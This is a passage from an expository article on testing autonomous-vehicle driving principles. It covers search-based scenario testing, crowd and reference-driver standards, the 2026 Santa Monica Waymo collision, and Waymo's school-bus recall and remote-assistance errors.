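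They then built up the set one program at a time, each time adding the remaining program that was farthest from its nearest selected one. After 100 selections, each of the 3,132 remaining programs differed from its nearest selected one in at most two of the seven entries. The selected programs also included every manoeuvre and every combination of position and manoeuvre for the other road users.

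This is a sensible way to avoid near-duplicates, but programs that are close by this measure can test different principles. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the tested car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Placing the other car behind the tested car instead changes only one entry, but the tested car can then swerve over the centre line without risking a head-on crash. Engineers testing "protect the user" need both programs, even though the selection method might treat one as a good substitute for the other.

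### What searches based on traffic law found

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator called LGSVL. They gave Apollo the true positions of other road users because its perception software was still under development. The violations they found therefore weren't caused by the cameras missing a pedestrian.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws the researchers tested. Accidents occurred in 173 of the generated tests, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. They attribute the increase to a deep learning model in the newer version, which drove more aggressively. In some tests, Apollo drove fast in heavy rain or fog, or misjudged its distance from a turning bus while overtaking. In others, it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red.

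Some of the violations are less convincing. In one test, Apollo stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a green light, which Sun and colleagues count as a violation of Article 38. But their formula for that article requires vehicles to proceed on a green light, which the article only permits. Apollo may have driven badly, but it isn't clear that it broke the law.

The genetic search was only slightly better than random testing. Sun and colleagues ran each method four times on three scenarios with both versions of Apollo, using 420 tests per run. On average, the genetic search found about 23 of the 82 possible violations and random testing found 20.

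Liu and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 against ten Chinese and American laws, giving each testing method three hours of computing time. Their own method found violations of all ten laws, compared with nine for VioHawk, the best earlier method, and two for LawBreaker. It took 5.1 minutes per law on average, while VioHawk took 9.0.

Much of the improvement came from sharing scenarios between similar laws. A scenario that nearly makes the car run a red light may also help test the yellow-light rule, since both violations occur at the same stop line. Without sharing, the system found nine violations and took 8.6 minutes per law. The law it missed forbids driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it. With sharing, the search found a violation of this law by starting from scenarios developed for traffic lights.

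In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) aimed the search at the most serious violations. They tested Apollo 8.0 in the CARLA simulator against 81 formulas based on Chinese traffic law. A language model scored each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for frequency, and the researchers multiplied the two scores and divided by 4. Their method produced violations of all 81 formulas. At junctions of two-way roads, its scenarios contained 6.41 violations on average, compared with 4.11 for LawBreaker.

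The weighting gives a deadly but rare violation, with scores of 4 and 1, the same weight as a trivial but common one, with scores of 1 and 4. Engineers looking for rare conflicts would probably want severity to count for more. The problem of permissions also recurs in one of the five clauses that only Chi and colleagues' method broke. Under that clause, vehicles past the stop line may proceed on yellow, and a car can't violate that by waiting.

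### Why a high failure rate can say little

Chang and colleagues tested two non-commercial driving programs in a simulator called MetaDrive. One was a rule-based planner that followed a given path, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The researchers ran each program through 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports, with 30 sets of values for each scenario. That makes 6,810 drives per program, or about 38 hours if run one after another.

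The table gives the share of drives that were counterexamples and the average error value, which Chang and colleagues scaled from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

| Scenarios | Planner | Counterexamples | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
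| | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 |

A drive counts as a counterexample if it breaks any rule, so the 97% failure rate can include minor faults. The rules include keeping near the centre of the lane and avoiding strong acceleration, and a careful human driver who drifted slightly on a bend could fail too. The search deliberately looked for values that made the planners fail, so the rates don't estimate how often the planners would fail on the road.

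The error values are more informative than the counterexample counts. In common scenarios with only vehicles, the trained planner produced many more counterexamples than the rule-based one, but its average error value was almost the same, so its additional violations were probably of low-ranked rules. In the near-accidents with only vehicles, both planners failed almost every time, but the rule-based planner's average error value was nearly twice as high.

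An average can hide the most important drives. If one drive in ten has an error value of 0.9 and the others have 0.03, the average is about 0.12. Ten drives at 0.12 have the same average but may include no collisions. To find out whether a planner puts pedestrians first, engineers should count the drives that broke that rule and then watch them.

A high pass rate can mislead for the same reason. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a learned driving model against rules from the UK Highway Code. The model kept to a safe speed in every test in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, and in 98.4% of tests in poor visibility, but in only 43.6% of tests on icy roads. If one test in 20 involved ice and the model passed all the others, its overall pass rate would be about 97%, which would not reveal the problem with ice.

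After further training that rewarded the model for following the rules, it passed every icy-road test. In another group of scenarios, the same training raised compliance by only two to four percentage points.

### Searching for a conflict instead of any failure

To test a pair of principles, engineers need scenarios in which no available manoeuvre satisfies both. If a planner fails only because it brakes too late, the failure doesn't show that anything is wrong with its principles.

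They can search for these directly by changing the score. For each scenario, the program tries a range of manoeuvres, scores each one against both principles, and keeps the worse of the two scores. It then takes the lowest of these results:

conflict = the minimum, over all manoeuvres, of the larger of (violation of A, violation of B).

If the result is zero, at least one manoeuvre satisfies both principles. If it is above zero, every manoeuvre the program tried violates at least one of them. The search looks for scenarios that maximise this number.

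Suppose principle A is "don't hit people" and principle B is "stay on your side of the road". The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Scenario | Manoeuvre | A | B | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 20 m | Brake in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Swerve over the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian at 15 m | Brake in lane | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| | Swerve over the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

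With the pedestrian at 20 metres, the conflict score is 0, because the car can stop in its lane. If the tested planner swerves anyway, an ordinary search records a counterexample, but the fault is in the planner. At 15 metres the conflict score is 0.4, so the engineers have to decide which principle should take priority.

The result depends on which manoeuvres the program tries. If it never tries steering round the pedestrian within the lane, it may report a conflict that doesn't exist. The two scores also need comparable scales, or one principle will dominate the search.

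An ordinary search can also reveal possible conflicts between rules. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, the tested car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. With one set of parameter values, the tested car failed to give way and crashed. With another, it avoided the crash by swerving onto the wrong side of the road and out of the drivable area. When a car breaks different rules in different runs of the same scenario, those rules may conflict. Engineers then need to check whether braking earlier would have satisfied both.

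Another approach is to build the conflict into the map. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) did this in *TrafficSignBench*, a set of tests based on 34 traffic signs. Some of their maps have two routes to the same destination, and a sign forbids the shorter one. The longer route is always open, so the planner can reach the destination without breaking the law. A planner that puts arriving quickly above obeying the law will take the forbidden route.

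Smirnova and colleagues counted a test as passed only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination, so a planner couldn't pass by keeping the car still. Standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the tests. One of them, PlanT-2, improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after further training on drives that obeyed the signs.

The standard planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so these low scores don't show that they prioritized speed over the law. Retraining gave PlanT-2 both information about the signs and examples of obeying them, so its improvement can't be attributed to either alone. A fairer test of its priorities would be to give the original planner the sign information and check which route it takes.

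### Avoidable and unavoidable violations

If the car broke a rule when it had no lawful manoeuvre available, the rules may need an exception or a different order of priority. If it had a lawful option, engineers should first look for a fault in the planner.

Whether a collision was avoidable depends on how far back testers begin their analysis. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 mph could not stop in time for a pedestrian who stepped out 15 metres ahead. At 27 mph, it would have stopped about a metre short. The car could therefore have avoided the collision by slowing down a few seconds earlier, but not by braking once the pedestrian had stepped out.

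To find the last moment when the car had a lawful way out, engineers can rewind the simulation in small steps, perhaps half a second at a time, and try different manoeuvres from each point. They must then ask whether the car had a reason to act by that moment. If children were playing on the kerb, it should have slowed down. If a parked van hid the pedestrian and the street looked empty, the case is harder, although the van itself might have been a reason to slow down. The search should give the car only the information that its sensors could have provided at the time. Otherwise, it could find manoeuvres that the car would have had no reason to choose without knowing what happened next.

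Checking whether the car could have avoided a violation is especially important with some search methods. Liu and colleagues' system places other vehicles so as to shrink the area in which the tested car can drive lawfully. It measures progress by the share of the car's reachable area that is forbidden. If the car can reach 100 square metres of road and 60 of them are forbidden, the score is 0.6. A violation at this score was probably avoidable, because the car could still have used the other 40 square metres. At a score of 1, no lawful path is left, and even a perfect driver would break the law. Engineers could therefore use the same score to sort the violations after the search, but for those with a score of 1 they would also have to check whether the car's own careless driving had led it into that position.

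It also matters who caused the violation. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues studied, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Their default rulebook favoured a lane change to restore the required distance, but most people who judged the drives preferred the car to stay on course. The researchers suggest that the rules should distinguish violations the car starts from those other road users start. Without that distinction, a search could produce endless counterexamples by having pedestrians walk up to a stationary car.

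### What a simulated search can miss

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator. Sun and colleagues warn that a communication delay between the simulator and Apollo can cause a violation, because the software then reacts to an out-of-date position. They repeated each reported problem at least three times, but acknowledge that they can't rule out such errors. Even if a result is reproducible in the simulator, a real car may not behave the same way. Engineers can rerun important counterexamples in a different simulator or on a test track, with dummies in place of people.

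Simulator errors that hide real failures are harder to notice than those that produce false ones. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a swerve that would make a real car spin looks safe, and the search misses the scenario.

The other road users may also be unrealistic. The search gets a better score when the tested car fails, so it may find a driver who swerves into the car for no reason, which reveals little about the car's principles. Sun and colleagues let their program put obstacles anywhere on the map, and mention the possibility of a meteorite on a crosswalk. Smirnova and colleagues instead matched the speeds and density of their background traffic to recorded driving, and used a standard model in which other drivers react to the cars around them. This makes the tests more believable, but real people sometimes drive much worse than the model. Engineers probably need both kinds of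 search, and someone to check whether each strange counterexample could happen.

Finally, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Suppose engineers try 30 random sets of values and the car passes every time. If one set in ten caused a failure, there would still be a 4% chance of this result, so they can't confidently rule out a failure rate just below 10%. They can't make this calculation for a guided search, because the values aren't a random sample.

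A guided search can also settle too early on one solution. Chi and colleagues found that LawBreaker, which uses a genetic algorithm, sometimes gave another vehicle exactly the same path in different scenarios, and they attribute the repetition to this problem. On average, LawBreaker did not find about 59 of its 82 possible violations in each run. Some of these may be impossible in the scenarios that Sun and colleagues used, but a better search may find others.

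## Judging the behaviour and revising the principle

A search can find thousands of drives that break a rule, but people still have to decide which of them were wrong. They can ask what most people would prefer the car to do, what a careful and competent driver would have done, or what a court would accept. The same drive can meet one of these standards and fail another, so engineers should choose a standard before they see the results.

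### What people prefer

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge ordinary driving instead of the fatal dilemmas of the Moral Machine. The researchers, most of whom worked at the driverless-car developer Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. Online, 65 people who had driven in North America watched pairs of videos in which a car handled the same scenario in two ways, and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

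To get one verdict for each pair, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which scores every drive from all its comparisons. If one drive has twice the score of another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is two in three. The drive with the higher score counts as the crowd's choice.

Experts wrote a 14-rule rulebook without seeing these answers. It agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it didn't rank the most important rules broken in the two drives against each other. Chang and colleagues later tried their own ranked rulebook on the same data and reached 80.9%. The best of the trained programs they compared it with reached 82.3%. This was a random forest, which learns many decision trees from the data and combines their votes. The 80.9% and 82.3% results each varied by about two percentage points between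 test runs, so the difference between them may not mean much.

The typical annotator agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time, so both programs match the crowd about as often as an ordinary person does. When 24 people split 14 to 10 over a pair, a rulebook that gives the minority's answer is not obviously wrong.

A program can score above 84%, although people sometimes treat that figure as a ceiling. One that always predicted the crowd's choice would score 100%, which a person with their own opinions is unlikely to do. A program that scores above 84% is better than most people at predicting the crowd, but it isn't necessarily a better driver.

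The overall score also doesn't show which pairs a program gets wrong. The table sorts the pairs by how evenly the annotators split. The rulebook here is the experts', with a small decision tree for the pairs it leaves undecided.

| Annotators' split | Pairs | Rulebook agrees | Random forest agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60:40 | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60:40 to 70:30 | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70:30 to 80:20 | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
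| 80:20 to 90:10 | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Above 90:10 | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

In the bottom row, the rulebook conflicts with the crowd's nearly unanimous judgment on about 100 pairs. Engineers should look at these pairs first, because differences in taste can't explain the conflict.

The random forest does better in that row, but it made a worse mistake on a pair in which the car hits a pedestrian in one drive and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, but the random forest and a simpler trained model ranked the drive that hits the pedestrian as the better one. The rulebook can't make this mistake, because its top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians. Accuracy counts this error the same as a wrong verdict about lane position.

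Using preferences as a standard has other limits. Annotators found it hard to judge speed and comfort from a video, and the images didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The scenarios had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists. Annotators also had to choose one drive from each pair, even if both were unacceptable.

### What a careful and competent driver would have done

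Engineers can also compare a car with a reference driver, a simulated human with a stated response time and braking ability. United Nations Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without human help. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), such a system must limit risk at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and the regulation offers two models of that driver.

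Engineers use the models to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. They put the simulated driver in the same scenario as the system. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it was preventable, and the system should have avoided it too.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead at 5.1 metres per second. A reference driver in the same position who took 0.75 seconds to respond and then braked as hard as the car did would hit the pedestrian at 10.5 metres per second. The collision therefore counts as unpreventable, and the automated car passes easily.

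Whoever chooses the response time therefore sets the pass mark. Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, which is unimpaired and always watches the conflict. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks at a phone. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo bases the response time on data from human drivers who were looking at the road, and can make the test stricter by choosing a shorter one. But the test covers only conflicts in which the car must respond to another road user's action.

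The choice of scenarios also affects the result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises Regulation 157 for reducing its three types of scenario to particular sets of numbers without examining that choice. A driver model also may not drive like a person. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published model on 3,279 lane changes that people had made on motorways, and the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. The model was meant to help automated cars predict human drivers, not to set a pass mark, but developers of reference drivers need to run the same kind of check.

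### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road from behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

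Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's model predicted that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

We can estimate from these figures how much sooner the car responded. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If Waymo's model is right, the car clearly did better than the reference driver.

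But this comparison assumes a starting speed of 17 mph. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the car had kept to 15 mph for another two seconds and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before it reached her. A car braking from that point at the legal 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph.

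The federal road safety regulator took up the question of speed when it opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The car may have been able to detect many of these before the girl appeared, so engineers can argue without hindsight that it should have slowed down.

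In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the claim that a crash was unavoidable is unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the risks of the setting. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he says that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken a different route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), Reddy, Nassif and colleagues similarly object that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving.

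Waymo could reply that the car was going 17 mph, already 8 mph below the limit. The car might have slowed because of the school, which would be caution, or it might still have been accelerating after the turn. NHTSA asked the company how it maps school zones and sets speeds in them, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's response. Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

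### What a court would accept

A court would probably look beyond the comparison with an attentive driver, because the duty of care covers the whole approach to a hazard. Reed and colleagues note that a driver in bad weather can keep to the speed limit and still drive without due care, and the same applies here. The Dutch courts that Prakken studied expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes, and a child running into the road near a school is easy to anticipate.

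On the other hand, the law requires reasonable care, not the best possible driving. An injured person's lawyer could show that driving at 15 mph would have prevented the collision, but would still have to persuade a court that 17 mph was unreasonable. Annotators comparing videos of the two speeds would not have to decide whether 17 mph was unreasonable, and would probably choose the drive in which the car stopped.

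| Standard | Comparison | Verdict on the Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver starting at 17 mph | Impact at about 14 mph instead of under 6 | Passes |
| Careful driver who adjusts to the school | Might have driven at 15 mph and stopped | Probably fails |
| People's preference | A drive at 25 mph, or one at 15 | Probably wins against the first and loses to the second |
| Court | Reasonable care in the circumstances | Uncertain |

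The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. A developer who uses only the first row would see no reason to change the car's principles, while one who uses the second would look for a way to make the car slow down near schools.

### Five ways to revise a principle

If the planner followed its principle correctly and the result was still unacceptable, engineers have to change the principle or limit where it applies.

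Engineers can *add an exception* when a rule fails in a narrow situation that the car can recognise. For example, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a person if the oncoming lane is clear. Each exception makes the rules harder to check, because it can apply where nobody intended it. An exception that lets the car pass stopped vehicles also lets it pass a stopped school bus, unless the engineers exclude buses. Exceptions can also conflict with each other, and the number of pairs to check grows from 45 with 10 exceptions to 190 with 20.

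*Reordering priorities* can help when both rules are sensible but the wrong one takes priority. In one pair of drives in the Reasonable Crowd data, the car went slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the first drive and passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in the second. All 14 annotators preferred the first drive. The rulebook ranked the second drive higher because it places staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles. Swapping the two rules' order would fix this pair, but the car could then drive far into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimetres on its right. Helou and colleagues suggest keeping the order and ignoring a violation of the higher rule when it is small enough.

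Engineers would then have to choose a threshold, and changing it is often the simplest fix. The experts' rulebook required so much distance from pedestrians on the pavement that it favoured a lane change none of the 14 annotators wanted. Requiring less distance would prevent this but also let the car pass closer to a child who is about to run out. Making the required distance depend more on speed reduces the problem. In another pair of drives, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the one with the larger violation of the rule on distance from pedestrians in the road, because the car in the other drive was going much faster.

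Engineers can *narrow the operational design domain (ODD)* when they can't make the car behave well in some setting. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours. This would remove the risk from Waymo's cars at those times, but passengers would lose the service, and some would drive themselves instead, perhaps at 25 mph. The restriction also wouldn't fix the principle for playgrounds, summer camps and streets just outside the boundary. The Santa Monica collision happened 40 feet outside a slower zone, so a boundary drawn too tightly would not have covered it.

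Finally, the car can *ask a human*. This works only if the car can wait safely, and the person can be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had its signals on. The worker, in Michigan, answered no, although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Remote assistance would not have helped the girl in Santa Monica, because the car had less than a second to brake.

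### Priorities for each context

Chang and colleagues tested how much agreement with the annotators improves when each scenario has its own priorities. Their default order has five groups of rules for this data, because they left out progress and comfort. They kept the safety-critical rules at the top and used a program to rearrange the other four groups. The program tried swapping each pair of groups, kept the swap that most improved agreement, and repeated this until no swap helped. Agreement rose from about 81% to 86%, or to 85% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups, which keeps the result closer to the experts' order.

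One of these scenarios is the earlier case of several pedestrians walking up close to the car. The program matched the annotators' preference for staying on course by ranking predictable behaviour above the rules about distance.

The new order of priorities keeps the car on course when pedestrians approach it. If the annotators were judging who had caused the conflict, this is the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose instead that the pedestrians stand still and the car drives towards them. The car is now responsible for the short distance and should move away, but the new order would still keep it on course. A rule that counted only how much the car itself had reduced the distance would give the right answer in both cases. However, the car would then need to work out who had closed the gap, which is difficult when both are moving.

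If a car's priorities depend on context, the car must also be able to recognise the context. In the experiment, each scenario had a label and its own order of priorities. On the road, the car would have to identify whether it was in a crowd of approaching pedestrians or on an ordinary street, and if it got this wrong, it would apply the wrong priorities.

### Overfitting and rerunning old scenarios

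Some of the improvement to 86% may come from overfitting, where a revised rulebook fits its test scenarios too closely and does no better on new ones. Four groups of rules have 24 possible orders, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs of drives on average. Suppose two orders disagree on four of those pairs, and the annotators' choices on them are random. Each order will match two of the four choices on average. But if engineers look at the choices and then pick whichever order matched more, it will match 2.75 on average, although they have learned nothing about people's preferences.

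The usual protection is to test on scenarios that weren't used in the revision. Helou and colleagues divided their scenarios into five sets, trained their models on four and tested them on the fifth. Chang and colleagues used the same division when they tuned their thresholds, and agreement rose by only 0.9 percentage points, to 81.8%. They don't describe such a division for the scenario-specific priorities, so the two improvements aren't comparable.

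Engineers can overfit by hand as well. A developer who reconstructed the Santa Monica collision could make the car pass the test by extending the 15 mph zone on its map by 50 feet, but a child who ran out 100 feet further on would be no safer. A better test would vary the street, the time of day, the parked vehicles and the child's position. The developer should also keep some of these scenarios hidden from the people who revise the rules, and replace them once those people have seen the results.

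After each change, engineers need to rerun the old scenarios, because fixing one failure can cause another. If they reduce the required distance from pedestrians on the pavement, the needless lane change disappears, but the car may now hit a child in a scenario it used to pass. The average score may still improve if 50 other drives become slightly smoother, so engineers should compare the old and new results drive by drive. It helps to write down beforehand which results should change, so that they know to look for an explanation if any others do.

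This is practical in simulation, since 40 computers could repeat all of Chang and colleagues' drives with one program in about an hour. But replaying the old values isn't enough. If the revised car approaches a crossing more slowly, it may miss the pedestrian only because it arrives a second later, and a pedestrian who steps out a second later is now in danger. The engineers have to run the search again to find such cases.

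Testers also have to check on the road whether the repair worked. In November 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the company's 2025 software recall worked, according to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026).

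## What failures on public roads show

When a driverless car breaks a rule on a public road, outsiders usually see a video and have to guess the cause. The car may have lacked a principle it needed, followed a bad one, ranked a good one too high, or carried out the right one badly. Recalls make some of these causes public, because a manufacturer that recalls its software must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The company writes this description itself, so it is a good guide to what the company changed but doesn't prove that the company found every cause.

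### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

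Cameras on the Austin school district's buses record vehicles that pass the stop arm. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cites 19 documented violations by Waymo's cars as of 24 November. In one, the district said, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). Topka asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had refused to pause.

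Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two sensible principles: staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, and not holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then move the car on while the lights were still flashing.

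So the second principle was badly ranked. It had been in the software for some time, but this behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Before that release, the software had presumably seldom determined that the vehicle was blocking a school bus, so the two principles seldom conflicted and their ranking seldom mattered. Engineers who tested the new prediction software on its own might have found nothing wrong with it.

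Waymo's remedy stops the car from putting "don't impede" above "stay stopped for the school bus". This is better than correcting only the predictions, because another prediction error could then have brought the fault back. The new order needs its own tests, though, because it could lead a car waiting for a school bus to block an ambulance that comes up behind it.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on the recall only on 2 December, after its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, so the recall formally recorded a repair already made.

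The fault doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by late November. Blad reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some videos of cars that didn't stop for the bus at all. The recall concerns cars that were stopped or stopping and then set off again, so the cars that never stopped may have failed to detect the bus or its signals, which would be a failure of execution.

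### The car that asked for help

On 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

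The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. One more vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

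The car correctly followed the principle "ask a human when unsure" by stopping, waiting and asking the right question. But one wrong answer was enough to make it proceed. The agent wrongly said "No", and the car drove past a bus that was loading children. A wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait longer than necessary.

How much the car should trust a "No" depends on what its own sensors have detected. Suppose an agent gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. The table shows the chance that the signals are active after one agent says "No", and after two agents independently say so.

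| Chance of active signals, from the car's sensors | After one "No" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

In the third row, for example, the signals are active and the agent misses them in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of cases, while they are off and the agent is right in 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9%. When the agent says "No", the answer is therefore wrong 28% of the time. An agent who is right 98% of the time isn't reliable enough to overrule a car's detection that is fairly likely to be correct.

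A better rule would let one agent's answer keep the car stopped but require more evidence to release it, such as a second agent's agreement or a stop arm that the sensors register as folded. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, so the last column is optimistic. The rule would also keep the car waiting longer behind a bus that was out of service, which seems acceptable.

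### Did the recall work?

To help Waymo find the problem, the Austin district lent the company seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars, an official recalls in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Another two or three violations followed. Such a test can show whether the car recognises different buses. It may not recreate the moment when the car's software determines that the car is in the way, and it won't reveal a remote worker's mistake unless remote workers take part.

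The violations continued into the spring. The NTSB lists another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports one on 25 March. NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, and Chen quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

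NHTSA must be counting more than Austin's tickets, because Austin had recorded 19 violations by 24 November and issued 25 tickets in all by early March, most of them before or during the repair. Waymo's claim of a clean record since March also calls for caution, because schools were closed for the summer during part of that period and a citation usually depends on a camera or a police officer. Still, if the record held through the autumn term, it would be good evidence that the later changes worked.

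The query may also show that the November repair worked as Waymo said it would. The car on Oltorf Street drove on because of the agent's answer, and the order of its two principles may have played no part. Even if Waymo had corrected the ranking perfectly, its cars would still have passed school buses for other reasons. An engineer who reran only the recall scenario would then report success, while the district's cameras would still record the same violation.

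### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The December 2025 blackout in San Francisco tested the principle "ask a human when unsure" on many cars at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. This is a sound rule, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

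In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo says it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The figures come from an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about their remote workers.

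Seventy staff who can easily handle requests on an ordinary day can be far too few during a blackout. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so the staff can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute. If a power cut then makes 800 of those cars send a request every four minutes, the total rises to about 237 a minute, and after ten minutes about 970 requests are waiting. The next car to send one will wait about seven minutes for an answer, probably in the middle of a junction.

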